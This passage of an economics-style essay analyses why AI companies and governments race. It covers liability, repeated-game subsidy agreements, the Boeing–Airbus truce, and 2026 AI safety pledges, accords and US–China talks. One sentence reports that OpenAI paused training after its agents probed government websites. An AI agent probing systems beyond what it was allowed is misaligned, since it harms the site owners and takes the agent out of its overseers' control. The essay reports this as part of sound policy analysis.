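Cruise's experience illustrates why competition does not make every industry dangerous. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they can't skip clinical trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name three forces that make companies careful: customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

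They argue that these forces are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Regulators have trouble measuring the risk too, and a company can move to another country if it dislikes the rules.

Liability also gives a company too little reason to be careful when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would cause $300 billion of harm and that the company responsible is worth $50 billion. Extra testing costs $1 billion and makes the accident one percentage point less likely. The testing would save society $3 billion on average but save the company only $0.5 billion, so the company would skip it.

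Having few firms makes regulation easier in one respect, because inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty. But the fewer firms there are, the more likely a government is to see its own firm as a national champion and regulate it leniently. Robotaxis are a partial exception, because accidents happen on local streets and local officials can take away a company's permit.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they point out that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If frontier models remain easy to imitate, companies should have less reason to cut corners for a few months' lead.

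### When governments can keep an agreement

In the earlier subsidy game, two governments each earned more if neither paid a subsidy than if both did, but each had a reason to pay one. They can avoid subsidies if they play the game every year. Suppose they agree not to subsidise, and both will subsidise from then on if either breaks the agreement. A government that breaks it gains 200 in the first year and loses 448 in every later year.

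Whether it keeps the agreement depends on its discount factor, which is the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's. A government with a factor of 0.9 treats 100 next year as worth 90 now. The agreement holds if the factor is at least

(income in the year of breaking − income under the agreement) / (income in the year of breaking − income after it collapses).

The table applies this to an industry in which each government has one firm.

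| Governments | Yearly income under the agreement | Income in the year of breaking it | Yearly income after it collapses | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,152 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 576 | 900 | 199 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 119 | 360 | 14 | 0.70 |

Agreement is easier among fewer governments, but even ten should be able to agree, because few governments value a benefit next year at less than 70 percent of the same benefit this year. The model makes agreement look too easy, partly because it assumes that everyone notices a secret subsidy and responds within a year.

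With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, two governments could keep the agreement if the response took less than about 23 years. For ten governments, the limit is seven years. A government worried about the next election might have a factor closer to 0.8, which would reduce the limits to about five years for two governments and 19 months for ten.

Having few competitors can also make an agreement harder to keep if it means the winner gets more. If breaking the two-country agreement earned a government more than about 2,630 in the first year, instead of 1,800, the two governments would need more patience to keep it than the ten governments in the table need to keep theirs. If breaking it won the market permanently, no later punishment would matter, which is why a compounding lead in AI would be so damaging to agreements.

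According to Askell and colleagues, companies cooperate more easily if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, would all suffer badly without it, have little to gain from cheating and have little to lose when others cheat. In the subsidy game with two governments, the weak point is how much a government loses when the other cheats. A government that keeps its word while the other pays a subsidy of 30 earns 900 instead of 1,600, less than it would earn if both subsidised.

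*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to two AI companies. Each chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger of getting too far ahead of safety research is moderate, the companies could either both keep pace with it or both race. Both outcomes are stable because neither company would gain by changing its speed alone. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour keeping pace. But the companies could still end up racing even if safety research moved almost as fast as they did, so they would also need some way to agree to keep pace.

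### The aircraft truce

Large aircraft should be a favourable case for an agreement, because there are only two sponsors and they have dealt with each other for decades. Their 1992 agreement to limit subsidies lasted twelve years. But it was hard to tell who was breaking it, since Europe supported Airbus mainly with loans and the United States helped Boeing through tax breaks and military research. Punishment was also slow, since the WTO took 15 years to let the United States retaliate. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would gain from breaking the two-country agreement if the response took more than about 11 years.

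In June 2021 the United States agreed with the European Union, and two days later with the United Kingdom, to suspend their tariffs for five years. All three also promised to finance their manufacturers on market terms and to work together against unfair support elsewhere, by which they mainly meant China. The agreements set no new numerical limit on subsidies, so a government could interpret "market terms" generously.

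It kept the subsidy tariffs away but did not protect the industry from other disputes. In April 2025 the United States put a 10 percent tariff on most imports, including European aircraft. Later that year it exempted British and then EU aircraft as part of wider trade deals.

The truce's five-year term ran out in July 2026. The WTO's permission for both sides to retaliate does not expire with the truce, so the threat of retaliation remains. But whether the truce lasts beyond that date is a poor test of the model, because aircraft tariffs now depend on a much larger trade bargain. COMAC's growth also gives the governments that back Boeing and Airbus a reason to stop fighting each other, but it gives each more to lose by giving up subsidies of a kind that China has never agreed to limit.

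### Pledges and talks about AI in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on speed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

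Evaluators could help a later agreement by making cheating easier to notice, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are, so it would be safer for evaluators to report on dangers and broken promises than on how capable each company's unreleased models are.

Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On 22 September, Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* reported a new model from Amodei's own company. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.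 Five days later, Google announced its next frontier model. The Anthropic and Google releases are consistent with Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But the releases had probably been in preparation for months, so they don't prove that the companies ignored the essay or OpenAI's pause.

Companies may also have legal reasons not to agree among themselves on how fast to develop AI. Askell and colleagues note that competition law exists to stop firms from colluding at customers' expense, and that a promise to delay better products could look like collusion. They distinguish such a promise from an agreement on a minimum level of safety that leaves firms competing on everything else.

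On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised audits and safety controls in four layers, but Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could reduce the danger in other ways, but even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under the common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 percent.

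President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that in October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". An official with real powers could give the companies more reason to believe each other's promises. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, so American companies can still argue that slowing down would help China.

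An agreement between the governments would deal with that argument. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. That same month, the United States issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

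The talks and the rule are compatible. Each government benefits from hearing about the other's accidents even if it is trying to win, so an incident channel needs little trust and gives neither much reason to leave. A limit on speed would be much harder. With two governments, it would be clear who had to agree, but either could hope for a large and perhaps lasting gain by secretly exceeding the limit. They would need a way to detect a hidden training run within months, long before the side running it could turn it into a lead.
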